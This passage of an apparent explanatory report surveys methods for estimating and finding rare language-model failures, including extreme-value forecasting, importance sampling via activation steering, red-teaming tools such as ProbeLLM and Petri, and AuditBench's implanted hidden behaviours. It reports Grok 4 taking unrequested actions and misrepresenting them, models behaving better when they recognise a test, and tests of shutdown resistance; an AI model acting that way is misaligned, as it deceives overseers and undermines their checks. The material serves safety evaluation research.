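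The direction of an error also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure mode, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores (equivalent to a log-normal model of −log p), underestimated it in 72%. The baseline's fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

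The method also worked in a smaller test, in which Jones and colleagues counted harmful answers from repeated runs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In three cases out of four, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, its forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

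All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* that the trend may therefore reflect the spread of prompts in a collection more than the model's behaviour. If so, a forecast from one collection applies only to similar prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who study the model and adjust their prompts will break this condition. Their deployment sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion goes far beyond what they tested.

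### Why the method tends to overpredict

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. A line fitted to the top ten scores will on average predict too high a score for the worst prompt in deployment, even if the true scores follow a perfectly straight line.

One reason the forecasts are too high is that the tester plots the highest score in a sample of 1,000 at the one-in-1,000 point, when on average it lies somewhat beyond the true one. Another is that chance variation in the scores flattens the fitted line, so it reaches one in 100,000 at too high a score. Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply that the forecast score rises about a third too fast as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues had noticed in one of their applications that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the error grew the further they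 extrapolated.

For a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, the forecast score is too high by, on average, 1.5 times the amount the true score rises per unit of log n. If that amount is one third, as in the worked example, the forecast score is about 0.5 too high, which would put the worst prompt at 20% when it is really at 7%. A developer who acts on the higher figure will be too cautious, which is safer than not being cautious enough.

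The excess is only an average. Even if a tester knew the true line, the worst of n prompts would exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time.

With real scores, log S may not follow a straight line. If it bends downward at high scores, the method overpredicts even more, and if it flattens out, the method can underpredict. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using 5,000 conversations to forecast the most extreme of 50,000. The average error ranged from a clear overprediction to a moderate underprediction, depending on whether they scored toxicity, length or some other property. A tester therefore can't rely on the method's built-in bias toward overprediction to keep her forecasts cautious.

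### A failure mode missing from the sample

The most dangerous error occurs when the sample contains no example of a rare failure mode, meaning a distinct group of prompts on which the model is much more likely to fail. Suppose a mode makes up a share ε of all prompts. The chance that m evaluation prompts include none from this mode and N deployment prompts include at least one is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ] ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε)).

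If users will send 100,000 prompts and an average of three will trigger a particular failure mode, then its rate ε is 0.00003. A test sample of 1,000 prompts would contain 0.03 such prompts on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.03), or 97%. The chance that at least one appears in deployment is 95%, so the chance that the tester misses the failure mode and users encounter it is 92%.

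In that case, all ten points on the tester's line come from other prompts. The line can fit them perfectly and predict that the worst prompt will fail 20% of the time, even though the missing mode contains prompts that fail nearly every time. Running the 1,000 prompts more often would measure their elicitation probabilities more precisely but would not reveal the mode. To have a 95% chance of including even one prompt from it, the tester would need 100,000 prompts, as many as her forecast was meant to cover.

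Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. A hot spring on the lake bed would make the prediction wrong, even if the shallow readings followed a regular pattern.

If a model's performance is uneven, this method is likely to miss some failures, because it assumes that the worst prompts are more extreme versions of the bad prompts in the sample. This is plausible if failure becomes gradually more likely as prompts get harder, but weak spots often appear without that gradual increase. Bhatia's puzzle model, for example, solved almost every scrambled board but failed on one that was a single move from completion. A line fitted to the model's ten worst results on 3,000 random boards would describe how it fails on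 heavily scrambled boards, but would not help predict failures on nearly solved ones.

If the tester can name the failure mode in advance, she can make it a stratum and fit a separate line to it. Otherwise, she has to search for failures directly.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They randomly split a pool of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the first, and measure how far the worst scores in the second fall from it. The *forecastability loss* is the sum of the squared gaps, weighted so that each order of magnitude of deployment size counts equally. They then fine-tune the model to reduce this loss, making a fresh split at every step.

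The simplest form of this training often made models predictable by worsening many of their scores. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would raise the risk on a prompt. The main way to bring a surprisingly bad prompt closer to the line is then to make the model safer on it.

Two small experiments tested this. In the first, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks to extract it. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and usually contained no attacks, while each deployment set had 891 prompts and contained about three attacks on average. On passwords not used in training, the new training cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 20 for ordinary training against leaks. Both made leaks extremely unlikely, but the new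 training changed the model's behaviour in normal conversations far less.

The second experiment used a program that moves around an eight-by-eight grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of layouts were full of traps. The new training reduced the program's worst shortfall from the best possible score by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training. The forecasts improved about equally under both kinds of training, by factors of 14 and 15. After a simple linear correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

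These results do not show that the remedy works on unknown modes. The training data included the same kinds of attacks and traps as the test data, and only the passwords and layouts were new. A developer who can supply examples of a mode for training already knows that it exists. The effect was also much smaller in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, where the error fell by a factor of only 1.4 in three runs. That model's forecasts were more accurate to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

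### Importance sampling

The Gumbel-tail method requires the elicitation probability of each prompt, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling takes many runs. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs will include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

*Importance sampling* gets around this by drawing answers from an altered model that produces the behaviour often. The tester then weights each answer by how likely the original model is to give it, relative to the altered one. If p(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the altered model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

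(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The same kind of correction made one sample of leases usable for two law firms. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives one 0.01% of the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Each is weighted by the ratio of the two rates, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate of 0.01%.

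Angell and colleagues made their altered models by *activation steering*. They recorded a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it was writing. Steering too strongly produces harmful answers that the original model would hardly ever give, which makes the importance weights vary widely. To reduce this variation, they blended the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words, and searched for the settings whose estimates varied least.

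The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison is imprecise at that probability, because direct sampling used 10,000 runs per request and would produce only about one harmful answer. It also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, which is where testers most need the method.

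Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.15%. The first figure is too small to confirm with any practical amount of direct sampling, but directly sampling the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in fewer runs. A low estimated risk for one wording is therefore poor evidence that another wording of the same request is also low-risk.

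These estimates can be used to forecast results on new prompts. If a share F of evaluation prompts have an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, reworded versions of the same requests may have appeared in both groups, which would make this an easier test than predicting the worst case in a set of unrelated requests.

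### A framework from physics

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026; ICML) adapts methods that physicists and chemists have long used to estimate the probability of events too rare to simulate directly. It defines the rare event as an extreme value of some score, estimates its probability, and then studies examples of it.

They use importance sampling, but they don't build an altered model. They multiply the original probability of each text x by a factor that depends on its score φ(x):

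p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) × p(x) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours high scores, and a larger negative value favours them more strongly. To sample from this *tilted distribution*, a program cuts an existing text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that produces the right mix in the long run. The program repeats this for several values of λ and combines the results.

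Dorman and colleagues tested the framework on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to measure how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about the same number of generated words, direct sampling found few or no examples at the extremes, while the tilted samples covered them well. Some of the strangest stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave such text a fairly high probability even though no person would write it.

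According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to reach texts with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. Nobody can check that probability by direct sampling. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues consider only their order of magnitude reliable.

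The framework requires a score that rises gradually towards the event. Readability rises this way, but "the agent deleted the database" is either true or false, so nearly every sample would score zero. For such events, Dorman and colleagues recommend finding a smoother quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely.

### The altered distribution must cover the failures

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average if the altered distribution can produce every failure that the original can. Even then, it is possible for nearly all individual estimates to be wrong.

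Suppose the one-in-10,000 risk comes from two kinds of harmful answer. The original model gives openly harmful advice 6 times in 100,000 and hides the same advice in a story 4 times in 100,000. Steering raises the open kind to 30% of answers but lowers the stories to 1 in 100,000. If a tester draws 500 answers from the steered model, there is a 99.5% chance that none of them is a harmful story. The tester will then find about 150 openly harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimate the risk at 0.006%, when the true figure is 0.01%. In the other 0.5% of tests, a story turns up with a weight of 4, and the estimate jumps to about 0.8%, which is 80 times too high. The average over many tests is exactly right, but the estimate from any single test is likely to be too low and occasionally far too high.

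Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this problem. If μ is the true probability, N the number of samples, and r the share of the altered model's answers that are failures, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here χ² is the chi-squared mismatch between the failures of the original model and those of the altered one. In the example, the bracket is about 16,000 for the altered model and about 10,000 for direct sampling, so the altered model gives a less precise estimate even though it fails thousands of times more often. If the altered model produced the two kinds of failure in the same proportions as the original, the mismatch would be zero and the bracket would be about 2.3.

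The tester cannot see this in her results, because her 150 failures have identical weights, as they would in a very precise estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Schwarzer and Niekum similarly object that to build an altered distribution that covers all the failures, a tester generally needs the information about them that she hoped to get from it. A jagged model makes this harder, since examples of one kind of failure may not help her find another.

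Long answers add to the difficulty because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for each word or word fragment, so small differences compound. If the altered model makes each of 100 words 10% less likely than the original does, the answer gets a weight of about 38,000.

Yang and colleagues' method changes the model's weights by training it with a signal that tends to accompany the failure. If the failure is an agent deleting data without permission, for example, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty discourages the altered model from concentrating on a few easy routes to the failure. If the signal is too narrow, it misses some failures that the penalty can't recover, whereas a signal that is too broad only wastes samples.

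They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In their most verifiable tests, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Dorman and colleagues' sampling method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000, which is a reason to doubt that the one-in-a-hundred-trillion result would carry over to events without a helpful score.

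### Estimates without reweighting an altered model

Liu and colleagues draw every word from the original model, which avoids the altered distribution. Their method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, generates many answers at once, pausing at intervals to allocate more of the sampling budget to the unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model's internal activity suggests that four of them are more likely than the others to fail. The program samples 50 copies from those four and divides their total weight of 0.04 equally, so each copy has a weight of 0.0008. It reduces the other 96 to 50, which share the remaining 0.96. The model then continues all 100 separately. If five of the copies made from the original four fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%.

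The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program sorts the answers, because the total weight of each group stays the same. Poor sorting only makes the estimate less precise. But a failure that starts out looking harmless gets fewer continuations than it would under direct sampling, so the method can still miss it in most tests.

Pernice and Aranguri extrapolated from a less safe model without weighting the samples. They blended Qwen 3 4B with a version that no longer tended to refuse, and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. As the share of the original model increased, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line. They extended that line to estimate the compliance rate of the original model alone.

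The researchers took prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 runs and tried to identify which ones would produce a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling. The test measured how well the method sorted prompts by risk, so it provides less evidence about how well the method estimates the failure rate itself. The straight-line trend has also been observed in only one pair of models, and there would be no trend to extend for a failure that the less safe model doesn't share.

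## Searching for failures instead of sampling at random

The methods for estimating rare failures need a starting point, such as prompts that nearly caused a failure or an altered model that fails in the same way. A tester who has neither can search for failures by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

Random sampling mostly tests tasks the model does well. If a weak spot covers one task in 1,000 and the model fails half the tasks in it, a randomly chosen task has a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing the problem. After finding one such failure, a tester has roughly an even chance of finding another by trying a close variant of that task. Random sampling is still needed to estimate how often a model fails, but searching is better for learning where it fails or whether it can fail at all. Searching therefore suits developers who want examples of failures to fix, and anyone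 testing a claim that a single counterexample would refute.

### How ProbeLLM searches

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an ICML conference paper, describes a program that searches for failures automatically. It first runs questions from an existing benchmark on the model under test until that model has failed some of them. A second language model, the generator, then writes new questions in one of two modes. In Macro mode, the program groups earlier questions by topic, shows the generator a typical one from each group, and prompts it to write something different. In Micro mode, the generator changes a detail in one earlier question, such as a name, to test whether the failure recurs.

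To divide its effort between the modes, the program gives each a score:

failure rate so far + β × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of tests in that mode, N is the number in both, and β sets how strongly the program favours the mode it has tried less. The mode with the higher score gets the next test.

Suppose β is 1, and the program has run 40 Micro tests with 20 failures and 10 Macro tests with 3 failures. Micro scores 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81, and Macro scores 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93. The program therefore runs a Macro test next, even though Micro has found failures more often. If Macro's failure rate stays at 30%, the program will switch back to Micro after about six more tests. It uses the same kind of score to choose which earlier question to build on.

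ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer. The generator works out a reference answer with the help of web searches and Python code, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the target's answer matches it. In a sample checked by hand, five annotators found about 94% of the reference answers correct and agreed with all of GPT-5.2's verdicts. Wrong reference answers do more harm in a search than in a random sample, because the program records a failure when the target was right and then directs more tests towards similar questions.

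To group the failures, the program first has a language model describe what went wrong in each one. It then converts each question and its error description into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together, and a clustering algorithm finds the dense groups. A language model then describes each group based on a few typical failures and a few at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target got right, which helps keep the description from being too broad. For example, if a model gets dates before 1582 wrong and later ones right, the pairs would help narrow the description from dates in general to dates before 1582. As a check, annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time.

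ProbeLLM ran 100 tests per dataset on each of 12 models. The five datasets were MMLU (exam questions), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). When GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, the models got 31% to 90% of them wrong, depending on the model and dataset. Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 38% to 67% of those from an earlier method, AutoDetect.

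ProbeLLM also found more varied failures than the existing benchmarks did. About 240 of Llama's failures on the benchmarks formed 4 groups, while about 240 from ProbeLLM formed 19. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of groups rose from 2 to 11. Each question cost less than ten cents.

### Petri and failures in conversation

ProbeLLM could not have found the faults in the joyless literature course that Fable 5.2 wrote for Mollick, because a course has no single right answer. A model may also deceive a user or encourage a delusion only after several turns of conversation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that searches for such behaviour. Sean Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that the company has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that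 evaluates AI.

A Petri test begins with a *seed*, a short description of a scenario. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the seed tells an auditor model to play someone at the start of a manic episode and see whether the target model supports destructive plans. The auditor might write that it has been awake for two days and wants to empty its savings and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can roll the conversation back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings. Only the auditor has a record of the first attempt, which it can use to keep adjusting its approach.

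A judge model then reads the whole transcript and scores the target from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy. It also scores the audit, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how realistic it was. Testers should check the audit scores first, since a target may look safe only because the auditor tested it badly.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

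Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested, with a median reduction of 47%. But the more realistic scenarios hid some opportunities to misbehave so well that some targets missed them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour could reflect only those missed opportunities. Petri 3.0, the version that came with the handover, has an add-on called Dish, which according to Anthropic can use a model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in deployment.

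### Why a search gives no failure rate

A search can prove that a failure exists, but the share of tests the model fails depends on how the tests were chosen. Importance sampling can't correct for this because nobody knows how often users would ask the questions that GPT-5.2 generated for ProbeLLM.

Huang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with other generators. The results for two targets on MBPP were as follows:

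| Model that wrote the questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash: wrong answers | DeepSeek-V3.2: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 70% |

Gemini did worse than DeepSeek on GPT-5.2's questions and better on Claude's. The eight-point gap on GPT-5.2's questions could be chance, but Gemini's range of 20% to 71% is far too wide to be chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works with different generators. It did find failures with all three, but these figures can't be used to rank the two targets.

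A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the model that writes the tests can miss them. It is unlikely to write good questions about an unfamiliar subject or to notice an error it would make itself, and it may refuse to write the tests. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests AI agents on serious misuse, reports that existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to elicit harmful behavior, which makes the target look safer than it is.

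*AuditBench* (2026) measures such blind spots with 56 models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours. An automated investigator did much better on some models than on others, and it did better when the behaviour had been trained in through artificial documents than through demonstrations. Success on one type of model therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Testers could also use prompt generators from several developers, though these may still share some blind spots.

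### Patterns that are not there

Once testers have collected failures, they usually look for what the failures have in common. Suppose a tester checks 41 properties of the test items, such as length and topic, and none of them affects the model. At the usual 5% significance level, about two will look significant by chance. If the properties are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

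*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for screening out such patterns. Its first test used a task designed to contain a real pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a set of tables. Some questions needed one lookup, from project to code, while others needed three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly.

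JANUS requires the tester to choose all the properties before looking at the errors. Here there were ten, including whether the question needed the longer chain. The researchers split the questions in half and used the first half to calculate how much the error rate differed between questions with and without each property.

To find out how large a difference chance could produce, they made 200 *decoys*. A decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the questions. The groups stay the same size, but any link with the errors is accidental. For a given threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

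(L/K) × D / R,

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys that reach the threshold. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%. Six of the ten real properties passed, so at most 12 of the 200 decoys could have done so, because (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

The second half of the questions served as a held-out check. A property passed if the difference was at least ten percentage points in the same direction as before. All six passed. Five involved the longer chain, and the model got 65% of the questions with that chain wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. In several errors, it gave the vendor or subsidiary instead of following the chain to the end.

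JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where the researchers had checked 7 and 41 properties respectively. They also ran SliceLine, a program that searches combinations of properties for groups with high error rates. On MuSiQue, where the overall error rate was 44%, SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57%. On LongBench v2, where the overall rate was 51%, it returned groups with rates of 85% to 93%.

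SliceLine's groups could still be real, because JANUS did not test the same combinations. But a program that tries many combinations and reports the worst will find groups with high error rates even if the errors fall at random. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 showed how misleading a selected result can be. In the first half of the data, 20 of 34 properties appeared to change the error rate by at least ten points, but only one of those beat the decoys. Questions with that property, a high density of names and similar phrases, had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the first half, but the difference was only 5 points in the second half.

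The absence of confirmed patterns is also weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a pattern 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 37 points with the MuSiQue setup and 47 with the LongBench v2 setup.

JANUS did no better than the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. That procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most 0.10 × r/L, and accepts every property up to that rank. With the same held-out check, it confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and none on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials with the LongBench v2 setup,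 compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%. Testers can therefore use the standard procedure, but they should keep the held-out check.

To run the equivalent check after a search like ProbeLLM's, the tester has to write new questions, some that fit a group's description and some that narrowly don't, and compare the error rates. ProbeLLM's annotators rated the descriptions against failures the search had already found, which can't show whether a description predicts new ones.

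### Estimating what remains unfound

A random sample can also help a tester estimate how often users will meet kinds of failure that no test has shown. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose 2,000 random runs show 12 kinds of failure, and six of those kinds occur only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is

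number of kinds seen once / number of runs = 6/2,000 = 0.3%.

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains the formula by leaving out one run at a time. The failure in the omitted run is of a new kind only if none of the other 1,999 runs showed that kind. This is true of six runs in 2,000, or 0.3%, so a service with a million uses a day could expect about 3,000 failures a day of kinds the tester has never seen. The estimate is rough, because nine such runs instead of six would raise the rate to 0.45%.

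*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library and counted the distinct paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below one in a million. No input had crashed the library. A first crash would have counted as a new path, so the estimated chance of a crash was no higher than that of a new path.

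A related formula, *Chao1*, estimates how many kinds remain unfound. For a large sample, the estimate is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If six of the tester's 12 kinds of failure occurred once and three occurred twice, Chao1 gives 6²/(2 × 3), or six more kinds. The estimate can be inaccurate. The estimated total number of paths in the image library was about 6,370 after 12 hours but 5,408 after a week, by which time AFL had found nearly all of them.

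If the 2,000 runs show no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero because there are no single occurrences to count. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, which is the figure to report.

### Random draws and stable kinds

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the next run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, but a search changes that distribution. Suppose a tester finds six kinds of failure once each and then has a generator write variants of all six. If every kind occurs again, none has been seen exactly once, so the estimate falls to zero even though the tester has learned more only about those six kinds and nothing about the ones still unfound.

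AFL also adapts to its earlier results, and Böhme's first study found that the estimates still worked reasonably well. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* later found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the risk when testing is adaptive. An engineer who relied on them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk level.

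The estimate also requires a stable way to tell kinds of failure apart. Suppose the 2,000 runs contain 40 failures. If a tester treats each failure as its own kind, the estimate is 40/2,000, or 2%, which is the failure rate, but it drops to zero if the tester calls them all "reasoning errors". Fuzzers avoid this problem because software identifies each path automatically, but language model failures have no such automatic labels.

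ProbeLLM's groups of failures would not work as kinds. Huang and colleagues varied the clustering algorithm's settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting. On average, those pairs shared a group under only 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the target. The algorithm also required at least 3 to 15 failures to form a group, so it could never produce the single-member kinds that Good–Turing counts. A tester should write down rules for telling kinds apart before counting, and have two people apply them separately.

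One run of an agent can also show several new kinds of failure, which inflates the estimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) recommends counting the runs that contain a kind of failure seen only once, instead of counting the kinds. If the six kinds seen only once appeared in four runs, the estimate would be 4/2,000, or 0.2%. In tests on eight programs, this method's median error was one-fifth that of the Good–Turing estimate.

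A tester who searches should therefore also run a random sample and keep the two sets of results apart. The tester can use the random runs to estimate the failure rate and what remains unfound, and the search to find more failures to study and fix. Looking for each failure found by searching in the random runs shows how common it is. If it appears in none of 3,000 random runs, then with 95% confidence it affects at most 0.1% of uses. If even that rate would be too high for such a serious failure, the tester can make the tasks where it occurred a separate stratum in the next round of tests.

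## Telling a real jump in capability from an artefact of the test

Suppose a model fails every item in one round of tests, and four months later its successor passes 60% of them. The successor may have gained a new ability, but scores can also rise sharply when ability has risen smoothly or not at all. Mistaking an artefact for a real jump raises a false alarm, while a tester who dismisses a real jump keeps relying on outdated results.

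| What happened | Why the score leapt | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A real jump | Ability rose much faster than before | See whether the leap survives the three checks below |
| A smooth gain seen through a threshold | An item counts as passed only if every step is right | Score the individual steps, or the probability the model gives to the right answer |
| A rare ability and a coarse sample | The older model succeeded too seldom for the number of runs | Run the older model many more times |
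| An old ability and better elicitation | New prompts, tools or attempts brought out what the older model could already do | Run the older model in the new set-up |

Several of these can happen at once. Two of the checks need the older model, and the threshold check needs at least that model's full answers, so a tester should keep the model and its answers for as long as possible.

### Thresholds and the dispute over emergent abilities

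Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often thresholds explain a jump in capability. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach some critical size, then rises well above that level. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

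Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that measures such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, show sharp jumps, while the probabilities the same models assign to the right words improve smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the claim that continuous measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance".

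Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps, the model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, and any mistake makes the result wrong.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 73.7% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |

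When step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to about 60%. A tester who gave each model 100 such tasks would probably see at most one success from the weaker model and about 60 from the stronger one. On 10-step tasks, the same improvement looks like ordinary progress.

Taking logarithms removes the threshold. The negative logarithm of the success rate is 50 times that of the step accuracy. It falls about tenfold, from 5.3 to 0.5, as the error rate per step falls tenfold. If mistakes cluster in some tasks more than others, success on long tasks rises less steeply.

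Replacing accuracy with a finer, continuous measure doesn't always remove a jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored models on two sets of exam questions, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a measure of the error in predicted probabilities. Both measures began to beat random guessing at about the same level of *pretraining loss* as accuracy did. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but only towards the level of a random guess. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous measures cannot remove the tipping point.

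A total score can also stay flat while scores on parts of the test change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. These patterns cancelled out for a while, and the total rose sharply once larger models stopped getting worse at the easy questions. A tester who groups questions by difficulty would see scores change before the total does. Wu and Lo use the same grouping to forecast where the sharp rise will begin.

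*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this literature, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail measure but gradually on a finer one. The answer hardly matters to a user who needs all 50 steps of a task right and sees the model's success rate rise from one attempt in 200 to three in five. If the 50 steps are an attack on a computer network, its defenders face the same jump. The finer measure matters because it gives warning. A tester who had seen step accuracy pass 95% and then 97% could have forecast the success rate on the whole task at 99%.

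### When the sample is too coarse to register an ability

If a model's chance of success is well below 1/n, a test with n attempts will nearly always show zero. Suppose five models come out in turn, each ten times as likely as the last to solve a certain problem:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in 20 attempts | Expected successes in 16,384 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |
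| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 164 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 1,638 |

With 20 attempts, the first four models will probably all score zero and the fifth about 10%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. With 16,384 attempts, the trend is visible by the third model.

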